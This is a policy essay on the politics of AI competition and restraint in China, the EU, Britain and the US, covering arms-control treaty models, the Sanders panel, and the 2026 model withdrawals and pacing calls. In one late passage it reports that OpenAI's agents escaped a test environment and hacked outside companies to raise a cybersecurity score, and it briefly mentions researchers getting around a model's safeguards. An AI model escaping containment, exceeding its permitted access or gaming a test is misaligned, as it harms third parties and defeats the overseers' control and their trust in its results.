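The Commerce Ministry says the controls would prevent misuse, such as attacks on critical infrastructure with malicious code written by AI. That may be one aim, but the controls would also keep valuable technology out of foreign hands, and they wouldn't stop a Chinese company from building or using a more powerful model at home. They are therefore mainly a form of competition, though they could also hurt Chinese companies. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that deploying a covered model overseas would count as an export, just as companies such as Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) are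 looking for foreign customers. The draft exempts technology that is already public, which gives developers a reason to publish their models before the rules take effect.

### Reasons for restraint in China

The Communist Party restrains AI most consistently where the technology could weaken its control of information. Kyle Chan of Brookings writes in *China is scared of AI* (2026) that most new models for public use must pass government tests before release. Officials don't want chatbots to say the wrong thing about Taiwan or help start a mass movement. They also worry about children's safety and about people becoming psychologically dependent on chatbots. These rules limit what Chinese companies can sell, but a model that satisfies all of them can still be dangerous if a hacker uses it.

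Fear of unemployment has grown quickly in China. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan describes asking roughly 12 influential members of the country's AI policy community to rank seven risks. Employment came sixth in early 2024 and second in early 2026. He stresses that the sample is tiny, but job risks have also become more prominent in official documents. The AI+ Initiative calls for assessing the risk that AI applications pose to jobs, and a national standard now explains how to do these assessments, though they aren't compulsory.

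Several of Sheehan's contacts traced the change to Wuhan, where Baidu expanded its robotaxi service in 2024. A local taxi company accused technology firms of snatching drivers' "rice bowls", and the complaint spread online after a robotaxi hit a pedestrian. Sheehan also heard that drivers had paralysed the service by repeatedly booking and cancelling rides, but he found no record of it. Since then, a labour arbitrator in Beijing has ruled that a company can't dismiss workers simply because AI can do their jobs.

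Xi has warned against "welfarism", his term for overgenerous state benefits. This limits how much the government can pay displaced workers, which gives it more reason to slow their displacement. But like American opposition to data centres, worry about displacement mainly concerns where and how companies use AI, so the government could slow the spread of robotaxis without slowing the development of more capable models.

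Few people in China support the kind of AI slowdown that Dario Amodei called for in September 2026, although attitudes are less hostile than official statements suggest. The foreign ministry accused him of "fearmongering". In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (2026), Sophie Zhuang and Matt Sheehan point out that his essay also called for tighter chip controls and described the Communist Party as a threat. Party officials could hardly ignore that, whatever they thought of a slowdown. Most Chinese technology and policy experts doubted Amodei's motives or doubted that a slowdown would work, but some influential policy advisers privately expressed interest in slowing development as one response to growing risks.

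### What outsiders cannot observe

China publishes its final policies but very little about the arguments that produced them, so its incentives are harder to study than those of the United States, where researchers can look up senators' votes, donors' payments and much of the defence budget. Sheehan isn't sure whether the NDRC coordinates AI policy itself or leads a committee that does. Sheehan has heard that He Lifeng, a vice premier, became personally worried about AI and jobs, but treats this as rumour. It is also unclear whether the Wuhan protest happened, since censors may have removed the evidence.

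Military-civil fusion is harder still to track, because Chinese officials have used the term less in public since it attracted American attention. Outsiders can sometimes find a contract between the army and an AI company, but they usually can't tell whether it was signed because the army needed the product, a general wanted a larger budget, or the company had political connections. They can't learn what officials privately believe about AI, even from the promotion data.

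### France and Mistral

In November 2023, as negotiators were finishing the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct instead.

France had a promising company to protect in Mistral, which was founded in Paris in April 2023 and was one of the few European developers with a chance of competing with the American leaders. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder, and he argued publicly that the EU's AI Act could kill European AI companies. President Macron warned that Europe would end up regulating technologies it no longer invented. Macron's warning and O's position are good evidence that protecting a national champion shaped French policy, although Macron may have supported Mistral without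 any lobbying.

France got only part of what it wanted. The final law imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra ones for the most powerful models, but it exempts many open models from some requirements. France had been more concerned about Europe's dependence on American companies than about China. In February 2024, while the law was awaiting final approval, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed European legislators who had heard that lighter rules would reduce that dependence.

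### The European Union's delay

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. A month later Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report for the European Commission, the EU's executive, in which he blamed Europe's economic lag partly on low investment and burdensome regulation. In July 2025 the leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause important parts of the Act for two years. The Commission said there would be no pause.

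In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 until as late as December 2027. It also proposed simplifying the Act, for example by reducing paperwork for medium-sized companies and removing employers' duty to ensure that their staff understood AI. Member states and the European Parliament both backed a delay in spring 2026.

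The Commission also had a practical reason for the postponement: the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and enforcing the rules without them could have caused a lot of confusion. The late standards are enough to explain the postponement, but not why employers should no longer have to train their staff. The simplification is better evidence that business pressure and worries about growth changed policy. Some of the pressure came from abroad, as the Trump administration had criticised European technology rules.

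Duties for developers of the most powerful models had begun to apply in August 2025, and the Commission did not propose to postpone them. The delay mostly helped businesses that sell or use AI in areas such as hiring and credit. It did little to speed up a European attempt to build more powerful models.

### Britain's change of emphasis

Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023 and founded an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. The Labour Party won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Labour had also made economic growth its main goal, and the economy barely grew in the party's first six months in office.

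In January 2025 the British government adopted a plan to attract data centres and spread AI through public services. At a summit in Paris on 11 February, it and the United States refused to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that about 60 other countries, including China, signed. Three days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the changes would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy". By the end of 2025 the government still hadn't introduced the AI law it had promised.

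Kyle's statement directly connects the new name with growth. The link between growth and the Paris decision is weaker. The government said the declaration lacked practical detail and did not adequately address national security. Critics suspected the government of trying to please President Trump, whose tariffs threatened British exports, but the government denied this. The declaration contained no binding limits, so refusing to sign it did not free British companies from any restrictions. The institute also continued to test models for dangerous capabilities, while leaving bias and free speech to others.

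In a survey published that March by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% of British respondents said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. Ministers may still have expected voters to judge them much more on wages and public services than on the lack of an AI bill.

### With and without elections

Leaders in all these places hope AI will bring growth. Companies everywhere ask the state for money or lighter rules, and are most persuasive when they present themselves as national champions. Local officials in China and the United States want credit for AI facilities. The Chinese government also worries about angry workers, even though they can't vote it out.

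Elections add to the pressure to compete by bringing in campaign money and opponents who can call a leader weak. But they also let American voters restrict data centres through ballot measures, as many did in the 2026 midterms, whereas a Chinese village has to rely on higher officials to object. The NDRC, China's economic planning agency, could ban local governments from small computing projects without persuading a legislature. Chinese policy can therefore change faster than American policy, toward either competition or restraint, if a few leaders change their minds.

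Campaign money matters less outside the United States. France bans companies from donating to politicians, and Britain limits what parties can spend on national campaigns. Neither country has anything like an American super PAC, yet both governments moved towards the AI industry's position. Tighter American campaign finance laws would remove one domestic incentive to compete, but politicians would still want economic growth from AI.

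## The political cost of cooperating with a rival

If the United States and China negotiated an agreement to limit AI, each government would have to get it past the people at home who could block it. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described this kind of diplomacy as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain both with each other and with their own legislators, ministries and interest groups. Terms that satisfy the foreign negotiators may lead legislators at home to vote the agreement down.

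In Putnam's terms, a country's win-set is the set of all international agreements that would gain the approval needed at home. Two countries can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap. The American win-set for formal treaties tends to be small because they need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block a treaty.

### A treaty that needs 67 votes

Suppose the United States and China negotiate a limit on the computing power that companies may use to train an AI model, and senators disagree mainly about how each country should check that the other is complying. Stricter checks would win over senators who expect China to cheat, but put off those who don't want Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

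| How each country checks the other | Votes gained | Votes lost | Senators in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reports its own computing use | | | 52 |
| Monitoring by satellite | 11 | 2 | 61 |
| Scheduled visits to data centres | 12 | 4 | 69 |
| Surprise visits to data centres | 7 | 8 | 68 |
| Inspectors also read the models' code | 2 | 15 | 55 |

The American win-set contains only the two versions of the treaty that include visits to data centres. If China's leaders would accept anything up to scheduled visits, the two governments can agree on scheduled visits. If they would accept nothing stricter than satellite monitoring, there can be no treaty, even though 61 senators would vote for one.

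A few votes can block an agreement. Suppose three senators who would have supported either kind of visit decide to deny the president a success before an election. Support falls to 66 votes for scheduled visits and 65 for surprise ones, and no version can pass.

But a small win-set can also strengthen a negotiator. With the original numbers, suppose China would prefer satellites but would accept scheduled visits rather than have no treaty. If the president could approve a treaty alone, Chinese negotiators might hold out for satellites. Because the Senate would reject that version, the president can truthfully say that the choice is between visits and no treaty. The economist Thomas Schelling argued more generally in 1960 that being constrained can be an advantage in bargaining. The constraint helps only if the other side believes in it and has something left to concede.

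Negotiators have reason to exaggerate the domestic political cost of cooperating. Soviet officials privately told the Carter administration that their leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had "spilled political blood" to reach an earlier nuclear arms accord and couldn't easily depart from it. Miller (1984), in *Politics over Promise*, takes this as a hint that domestic politics obstructed arms control in the Soviet Union too. The claim may have been true, but it was also a convenient reason to give for refusing a concession.

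### Why a dove's signature tells senators less

A hawk is a politician known for distrusting a rival and favouring strength, and a dove is known for favouring conciliation. According to an old saying, only Nixon could go to China. Richard Nixon was a hawk who had built his career on anti-communism, so it was hard to accuse him of being naive about communists when he visited Beijing in 1972.

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, turn this idea into a model of how legislators judge an arms treaty. The president knows whether the rival will comply, but most legislators don't. Each politician's payoff is

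(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m*/(*m* + *r*)

where *m* is the share of the country's resources that goes to the military and *r* is the rival's share. The first part is what remains for everything else. The fraction *m*/(*m* + *r*) measures relative military strength, and *g* is how much the politician cares about it. Hawks have a higher *g*.

Suppose the United States spends 12% of its resources on the military and its rival spends 4%. A treaty would halve both shares and leave the countries' relative strength unchanged, but the rival might cheat and stay at 4%. The table gives the payoffs for two possible presidents and for the senator whose vote decides whether the treaty passes.

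| | *g* | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkish president | 1 | 1.63 | 1.69 | 1.54 |
| Deciding senator | 0.64 | 1.36 | 1.42 | 1.32 |
| Dovish president | 0.25 | 1.07 | 1.13 | 1.09 |

All three do better with the treaty if the rival complies. If the rival cheats, the hawk and the senator do worse than they would have without the treaty, but the dove still gains, because this dove wants to cut military spending to 6% whatever the rival does.

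The senator can therefore infer that the rival will comply if a hawk signs the treaty, but learns nothing about compliance if a dove signs, because a dove would sign whether or not the rival will comply. With these numbers, the senator should vote for the treaty only if the chance of compliance is above 37.5%. A senator who initially puts that chance at 30% would approve the treaty if a hawk signed it and reject the same text if a dove did.

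### Endorsements and side payments

Some senators can judge a treaty nearly as well as the president, usually because they have spent years on a defence or foreign relations committee. Other senators rely on their guidance. During the debate over a 1979 arms treaty, Senator Lawton Chiles complained that the subject hurt your head, "so you look around for somebody you can trust".

These specialists tend to be more hawkish than other senators, and a dovish president who needs their endorsement may have to offer side payments. These are concessions to domestic opponents, such as a weapons programme, in return for accepting an agreement. Kreps and colleagues call the larger concessions that doves have to make the ratification premium.

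In the model, an endorsement carries information even when everyone knows that the president secured it with a side payment, because a specialist requires a larger payment to endorse a dangerous treaty than a safe one. A specialist who is as hawkish as the president in the top row of the table, but belongs to the opposing party, might gain 0.08 from denying the president a success. If the rival will comply, the treaty itself is worth 0.06 to the specialist, so a side payment worth 0.02 is enough. If the rival will cheat, the specialist loses 0.09 from the treaty and requires a payment worth 0.17. Other senators can judge the treaty by the size of the payment if they can see it.

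In return for supporting an arms control treaty, senators usually get military spending that the treaty doesn't cover. A senator can demand a new submarine and look prudent, but would look corrupt for endorsing the treaty in return for a new bridge. The country's total military effort may therefore fall much less than the treaty suggests. Voters are more likely to notice the treaty than the submarine, so a president can keep a reputation as a dove while spending more on arms than a moderate would have.

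Partisanship increases the concession needed to win the specialist's endorsement of a safe treaty. If the specialist's gain from denying the president a success rises from 0.08 to 0.12, that concession triples, from 0.02 to 0.06. Outsiders can't tell from a senator's behaviour whether the resistance comes from partisanship or genuine distrust of the rival.

### How voters at home and abroad react

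Survey experiments are a better guide than past treaties to how voters judge hawks and doves, because they can show people a hawk and a dove pursuing the same policy. Past treaties were negotiated by different presidents in different circumstances. Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, ran a series of these experiments and found that hawks are better placed domestically to start reconciling with a foreign enemy. Voters had more confidence in reconciliation when a hawk pursued it, and were more likely to see a hawk who did so as a moderate. Hawks kept their advantage whether the attempt succeeded or failed.

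The foreign public may react in the opposite way. In two experiments in 2021, almost 4,600 Americans read about a future Russian leader, described as either a hawk or a dove, who closed military bases in the Arctic. They then said whether the United States should close some of its own. When the United States was the stronger power in the region and Russia closed one of its seven bases, about 30% of those who read about a hawk wanted to respond in kind, compared with about 46% of those who read about a dove.

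When Russia was the stronger power and stayed stronger after closing one base, only 17% of Americans wanted to respond in kind to a hawkish Russian leader, and describing the leader as a dove added less than three percentage points. Closing most of the bases made Americans more willing to respond, but it didn't significantly narrow the gap between their responses to hawks and doves. If people in China think similarly, an American hawk who could sell an AI agreement at home might have more trouble than a dove would in convincing them that the offer was sincere. Because China is behind in AI, it might also be reluctant to respond to a small American concession, whoever made it.

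Chinese leaders don't have to win elections, which may change the kind of leader best placed to make peace. Goldfien argues in *To Agree or Not to Agree* that hawks have the advantage in democracies and doves in autocracies. An unelected leader has little need to convince the public that a deal is wise, and the elites who could remove such a leader usually know enough about foreign affairs to judge it themselves. Goldfien studies two cases in which an elected hawk made peace with an unelected dove: Ronald Reagan with Mikhail Gorbachev, and Israel's Menachem Begin with Egypt's Anwar Sadat. By this reasoning, a dovish leader in Beijing could matter as much as a hawkish one in Washington. But Goldfien chose two successes, so the cases can't show how often the same pairing fails.

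### Hawks with an election ahead

A hawk who could get a deal approved may still not want one before an election. Melnick and Smith (2022), in *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections*, model a foreign power that can offer a deal to the incumbent before an election and, if there is no deal, to the winner afterwards. The deal requires a concession of size *x* from the incumbent's country. Each politician values the deal at a fixed benefit minus *x*² and values having no deal at zero. In their example, the fixed benefit is ¼ for a hawk and ½ for a dove.

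A moderate concession of ⅓ brings a loss of ¹⁄₉, which both the hawk and the dove would accept. A large concession of ⅔ brings a loss of ⁴⁄₉, which only the dove would accept. If the two countries have no deal by the election, the foreign power will demand the large concession from a dove but only the moderate one from a hawk. Voters who look ahead therefore have a reason to keep a hawk in office.

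Signing the moderate deal before the election would remove that reason, because the deal would stay in force whoever won. A hawk who cares enough about winning will reject it, even though both sides would benefit from it. This result depends on voters looking ahead. If they instead reward leaders for what they have already achieved, the hawk has no electoral reason to refuse.

Melnick and Smith don't test this theoretical result against data. The closest parallel in the arms control record is from 1976, when President Gerald Ford was fighting Ronald Reagan for the Republican nomination. As Miller recounts, Ford stopped using the word "détente" and put a nearly complete arms treaty on hold, a decision he later regretted. But Ford was defending himself against a more hawkish opponent, whereas the hawk in the model is trying to keep an advantage over a dove. Elections can also encourage agreements.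 In 1972 an arms deal helped Nixon present himself as a peacemaker while critics attacked his conduct of the Vietnam War.

### What presidents paid for arms control

If cooperating with a rival is politically harder for doves, Democratic presidents should have had to make bigger concessions than Republican ones for similar treaties, since Democrats have generally been the more dovish party on arms control. The table covers four treaties that Democrats signed and, for comparison, one that Nixon signed.

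| Treaty | President who signed it | Senate vote | What the president gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Kennedy, Democrat | 80–19 | Underground tests stayed legal, and the United States promised to continue them |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Nixon, Republican | 88–2 | Money for the Trident submarine and B-1 bomber |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter, Democrat | None; withdrawn in 1980 | Defence spending growth of about 4%, up from a planned 3% |
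| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | Clinton, Democrat | 48–51, in 1999 | A programme to keep warheads reliable without testing them |
| New START, 2010 | Obama, Democrat | 71–26 | About $85 billion over ten years for modernising nuclear weapons |

Kennedy won domestic support mainly by accepting a narrower treaty. He wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but the military's Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed that, and he didn't think the Senate would approve a treaty without their support. He settled for a ban that allowed testing underground. In return for the chiefs' support, he agreed to conditions that included a vigorous programme of underground tests. Senator Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat, gave a crucial endorsement. The case fits the account of endorsements and side payments better than the claim about doves, since Kennedy had campaigned in 1960 on the supposed missile gap and is hard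 to class as a dove.

Nixon had to satisfy the military too. His defence secretary and the Joint Chiefs demanded new weapons in return for supporting the 1972 agreements, known as SALT I. But Nixon had already asked Congress for more money for Trident, and his adviser Henry Kissinger later said that these were steps they were "determined to do anyway". The need for military support may have done the most harm by discouraging a ban on missiles with multiple warheads. According to Miller, Nixon and Kissinger did not pursue one partly because they thought the military would demand too much in return. The number of deployed American warheads doubled between 1971 and 1980, and the Soviet number tripled.

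Jimmy Carter promised in his inaugural address to work toward eliminating nuclear weapons, and later cancelled the B-1 bomber. When he signed SALT II in June 1979, even some Democrats thought him too soft to trust. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat, compared the treaty to appeasing Hitler at Munich. Howard Baker, the Senate Republican leader, who wanted to run for president, also opposed it. Carter's aides turned to Sam Nunn, a Democrat from Georgia whom other senators respected on defence.

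Nunn wanted military spending to grow by 4% to 5% a year after inflation. Carter, who had asked for 3%, publicly resisted, then announced about 4% on 12 December. By then Iranian militants had taken American diplomats hostage, and Washington had been arguing over a Soviet brigade in Cuba. Two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter gave up on the treaty. Kreps and colleagues think the spending increase had nearly won him ratification. That is plausible but unproven, because Nunn and 18 other senators were still complaining about American military weakness five days after the announcement.

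The 1999 defeat shows that side payments don't always work. Only 7% of the Republicans who voted supported the ban on all nuclear tests, compared with 76% for the narrower ban in 1963. Bill Clinton had backed an expensive programme for maintaining the nuclear arsenal without test explosions, but no leading Republican hawk endorsed the treaty in return. One possible reason is that the programme was already under way, so its supporters didn't need to approve the treaty to get it. Opponents also doubted that the United States could detect very small tests. Relations between the parties were also bitter after Clinton's impeachment trial, which had ended in his acquittal that February.

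Barack Obama's New START treaty is the clearest case of a ratification premium, because a Republican president had recently made a similar agreement. George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads, and no senator voted against it. New START lowered the limit to 1,550. Obama needed at least nine Republican votes, and his officials contacted Senator Jon Kyl, the leading Republican on the subject, at least 30 times. They promised $80 billion to modernise nuclear weapons and later added $4.1 billion. Kyl still opposed the treaty, but another conservative Republican, Bob Corker, supported it.

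Obama being a dove explains at most part of the $85 billion, because he agreed that the arsenal needed some modernisation and would have paid for part of it anyway. Other things had also changed since 2002. Russia had invaded Georgia, the two American parties had moved further apart, and the old inspection rules had expired, so New START needed new ones. Across all the major treaties with Moscow since 1945, Democratic presidents won smaller majorities than Republican ones, but there was no significant difference in how often their treaties passed.

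Shortly before the Senate voted on New START, 83% of Americans told Pew Research Center that they had heard little or nothing about the treaty. Obama made concessions to win over senators, although most of the public already supported it.

### The attacks on Bernie Sanders

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, held a panel at the Capitol on 29 April 2026 about the danger of humans losing control of AI. The panel included Max Tegmark of MIT and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports that the Chinese participants, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, joined online. Both have advised the Chinese government.

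The criticism began before the event. Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* quotes a post in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". Bessent said the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican, accused Sanders of wanting to give China "a seat at the table", according to Fox News (2026). Senator Dave McCormick called the approach "crazy" in an interview with Fox. A Washington Post editorial called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy, according to Pekingnology, a newsletter about China.

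Sanders replied that if President Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, American and Chinese scientists could sit down with each other (Semafor, *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI*, 2026). Two weeks later, at the summit in Beijing, Bessent described American talks with China about AI guardrails and said that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance" (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). China then confirmed plans for an official dialogue on AI (Brookings, 2026).

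This looks like the hawk's advantage, with Trump as a possible example of a hawk who can make a deal. But Trump and Sanders wanted different things. Bessent described the talks as a way to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, which would not slow either country down. Sanders welcomed the talks in *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* but asked for more, including shared "redlines" for dangerous AI behaviour. He had also proposed a halt to building data centres, which Democratic senator Mark Warner had called "idiocy" that would help China. Some critics may have objected to Sanders's policies as much as to his guests. Trump's talks had sceptics too, and Semafor found that opinion on them did not divide neatly by party.

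There is little sign that the attacks hurt Sanders or changed his behaviour. He won a six-year term in 2024, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that he announced legislation in September 2026 to ban superintelligence permanently. A senator facing a difficult election might see more risk in hosting such a panel. In April, Responsible Statecraft described Sanders as the only prominent politician calling for serious international cooperation on the risk. His colleagues may have been afraid to join him, or may have disagreed with him.

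### How an AI treaty would differ

Nobody can yet know how much support an AI treaty would have, because no text exists. In a Program for Public Consultation survey, 77% of Americans favoured such a treaty, but only as an idea. Miller observed that during the Cold War the public supported arms control in general but was often lukewarm about particular agreements. In 1979 the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned against SALT II, published a poll in which only 20% supported the treaty. Among people with an opinion, 71% either opposed it or wanted more protection for American interests first. The committee had an obvious interest in that result, but an AI treaty would face similar campaigns as soon as its terms were public.

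Private companies as well as governments would have to obey an AI treaty. Governments own nuclear weapons, and Kreps and colleagues note that few interest groups lobby on nuclear treaties. But companies that expect to lose money from a trade agreement lobby against it and give Congress their own information. An AI treaty would be similar, so the president might have to satisfy Nvidia and the large AI developers as well as hawkish senators.

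Companies don't always oppose such limits. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires private chemical plants to report their activities and accept international inspections, yet the main American chemical industry association supported it. The Senate approved it 74 to 26 in 1997. But chemical weapons were not an important business for those companies, while a limit on training AI models would restrict the main product of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

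A developer that supported a limit could reassure senators as a hawk does, by backing something that appears to go against its interests. Senators would have to check that the limit really did go against them, because a company with the best model might gain from a rule that stopped others from catching up.

Side payments would be harder to design for an AI treaty. A president could win Senate votes for a nuclear treaty by funding a new submarine, because the treaty didn't limit submarines. The obvious concessions for an AI treaty are military AI programmes and more computing power for the armed forces, such as the $46 billion of computing infrastructure that the Pentagon requested for 2027. But those computers could also train the models that the treaty was meant to limit. China might reasonably refuse to sign if it expected the Senate to demand those computers.

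A president could avoid the two-thirds requirement by asking both chambers of Congress to approve an agreement as ordinary legislation, as Nixon did with the part of SALT I that limited offensive missiles. In the earlier example, the version with satellite monitoring had 61 supporters. It would fail as a treaty, but as legislation it would have the 60 votes usually needed in the Senate. It would still need a majority in the House.

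An agreement that rests on the president's authority alone needs no vote in Congress, but it is easier to abandon. Obama concluded a nuclear deal with Iran in 2015 without submitting it as a treaty, and Trump withdrew from it in 2018. China would have less reason to make major concessions on AI if it expected the next president to withdraw.

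## Why some restraint became politically easier in late 2026

Between June and December 2026, the US government forced an American company to withdraw its two most advanced AI models, and the heads of the four biggest AI developers called for a slower pace. The United States and China also set up an official dialogue on AI. These steps don't fit easily with the claim that domestic politics favours competition, but most of them were not binding, and the strictest binding one lasted 19 days.

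### A voluntary order and a compulsory letter

President Trump called off an executive order in May and signed a similar one on 2 June. The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), required nothing of developers. It has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are good enough at hacking to qualify for a voluntary review of up to 30 days. Just Security, a legal website, points out that Trump could not lawfully have created a mandatory licence without authority from Congress.

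Ten days later, the Commerce Department turned to export law instead. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the department's letter to Anthropic, which required a licence before any foreign person, even one of Anthropic's own employees, could use the company's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone that evening.

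According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the department acted after reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had revealed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point. Anthropic restored Fable on 1 July, after agreeing to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos remained limited to approved American organisations.

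OpenAI also held back a model, releasing GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request. It reportedly got approval for a broad launch about two weeks later. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the review process is now voluntary in name only. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. The administration finished its review framework in August but kept it secret. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), so developers can't look up what their models have to pass.

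The June letter may have had little to do with safety. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic over its dispute with the Pentagon. The delay to GPT-5.6 counts against this, because OpenAI had no such dispute. But OpenAI cooperated after seeing what could happen to a company in a dispute with the government, so the delay doesn't show that officials would have used the same force against it.

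### The industry asks for a slower pace

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident led OpenAI to pause its model training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare.

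A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". By early August it had 1,324 signatures, according to the software developer Willison (2026), including those of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They didn't ask the government to slow anything down yet.

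Pressure on the companies grew in early September. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), state legislators behind three AI safety laws urged developers to agree on a common pace. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Four days later, Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must improve AI capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

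Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). This was a change for Musk, who had reportedly lobbied in May against even the voluntary testing order, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* by the AI blogger thezvi.

The executives promised much less than the headlines suggested, and none of their companies agreed to a slower schedule that day. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Hassabis thought the details needed work. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* quotes Amodei's assurance that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

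AI developers had reasons to want the government involved. A company that slowed down alone could lose customers to its rivals, and companies that agreed to slow down together might break antitrust law. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to go public, and investors might have objected if either gave up revenue voluntarily. A legal limit that applied to every developer would solve all three problems.

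### What Trump said and what he signed

Trump responded on 14 September by dismissing as a "hoax" the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that he also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had said the day before that Congress shouldn't rush AI legislation.

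Less than two weeks later, Trump and Xi Jinping ended a summit in Washington with an agreement to hold regular talks on AI and create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the dialogue's purpose was to "exchange views on risks and benefits". An incident channel could stop an accident from turning into a crisis, but it doesn't limit what either country builds. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and wanted to keep it.

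In early November, Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he met Xi again, in Shenzhen. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that AI should not take major military actions autonomously. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. The same day, according to Bloomberg, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

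These remarks conflict less than they seem to, because a ban on autonomous military decisions or an incident channel would still leave companies free to develop more powerful models. Trump accepted measures that would do little to reduce the US lead and rejected those that might reduce it more. He also left himself room to call almost any new rule either a sensible guardrail or robust regulation.

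The American government kept competing with China throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. China threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. The two countries' trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, so a dispute about chips and minerals could soon affect the new dialogue on AI.

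### Amodei's November proposals

On 30 November, Amodei set out what a law to slow AI development might contain. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists his five principles:

- Developers would assess the risks of an advanced model when they start training it or using it internally, as well as when they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
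- Outside evaluators would work inside every leading company, much as supervisors do in banking.
- A much more capable model could not help build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except through safety work.
- Regulators would stop developers from passing certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement. If each new model can immediately help build a better one, the next model arrives sooner, and people have less time to find out whether the last one was safe. Suppose a generation takes 120 days to build, and AI help halves that each time. The next three generations take 60, 30 and 15 days. With a 60-day wait before each one, they take 120, 90 and 75 days, and the time between models can't fall below 60 days however much AI speeds up the building.

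Amodei left the capability limits unspecified, and Congress has not enacted any of his principles, but Anthropic has adopted some limits of its own. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and barred new frontier models for 14 days from helping to develop future ones. The company can reverse these measures at any time, but unlike a statement of support, they hold back its work.

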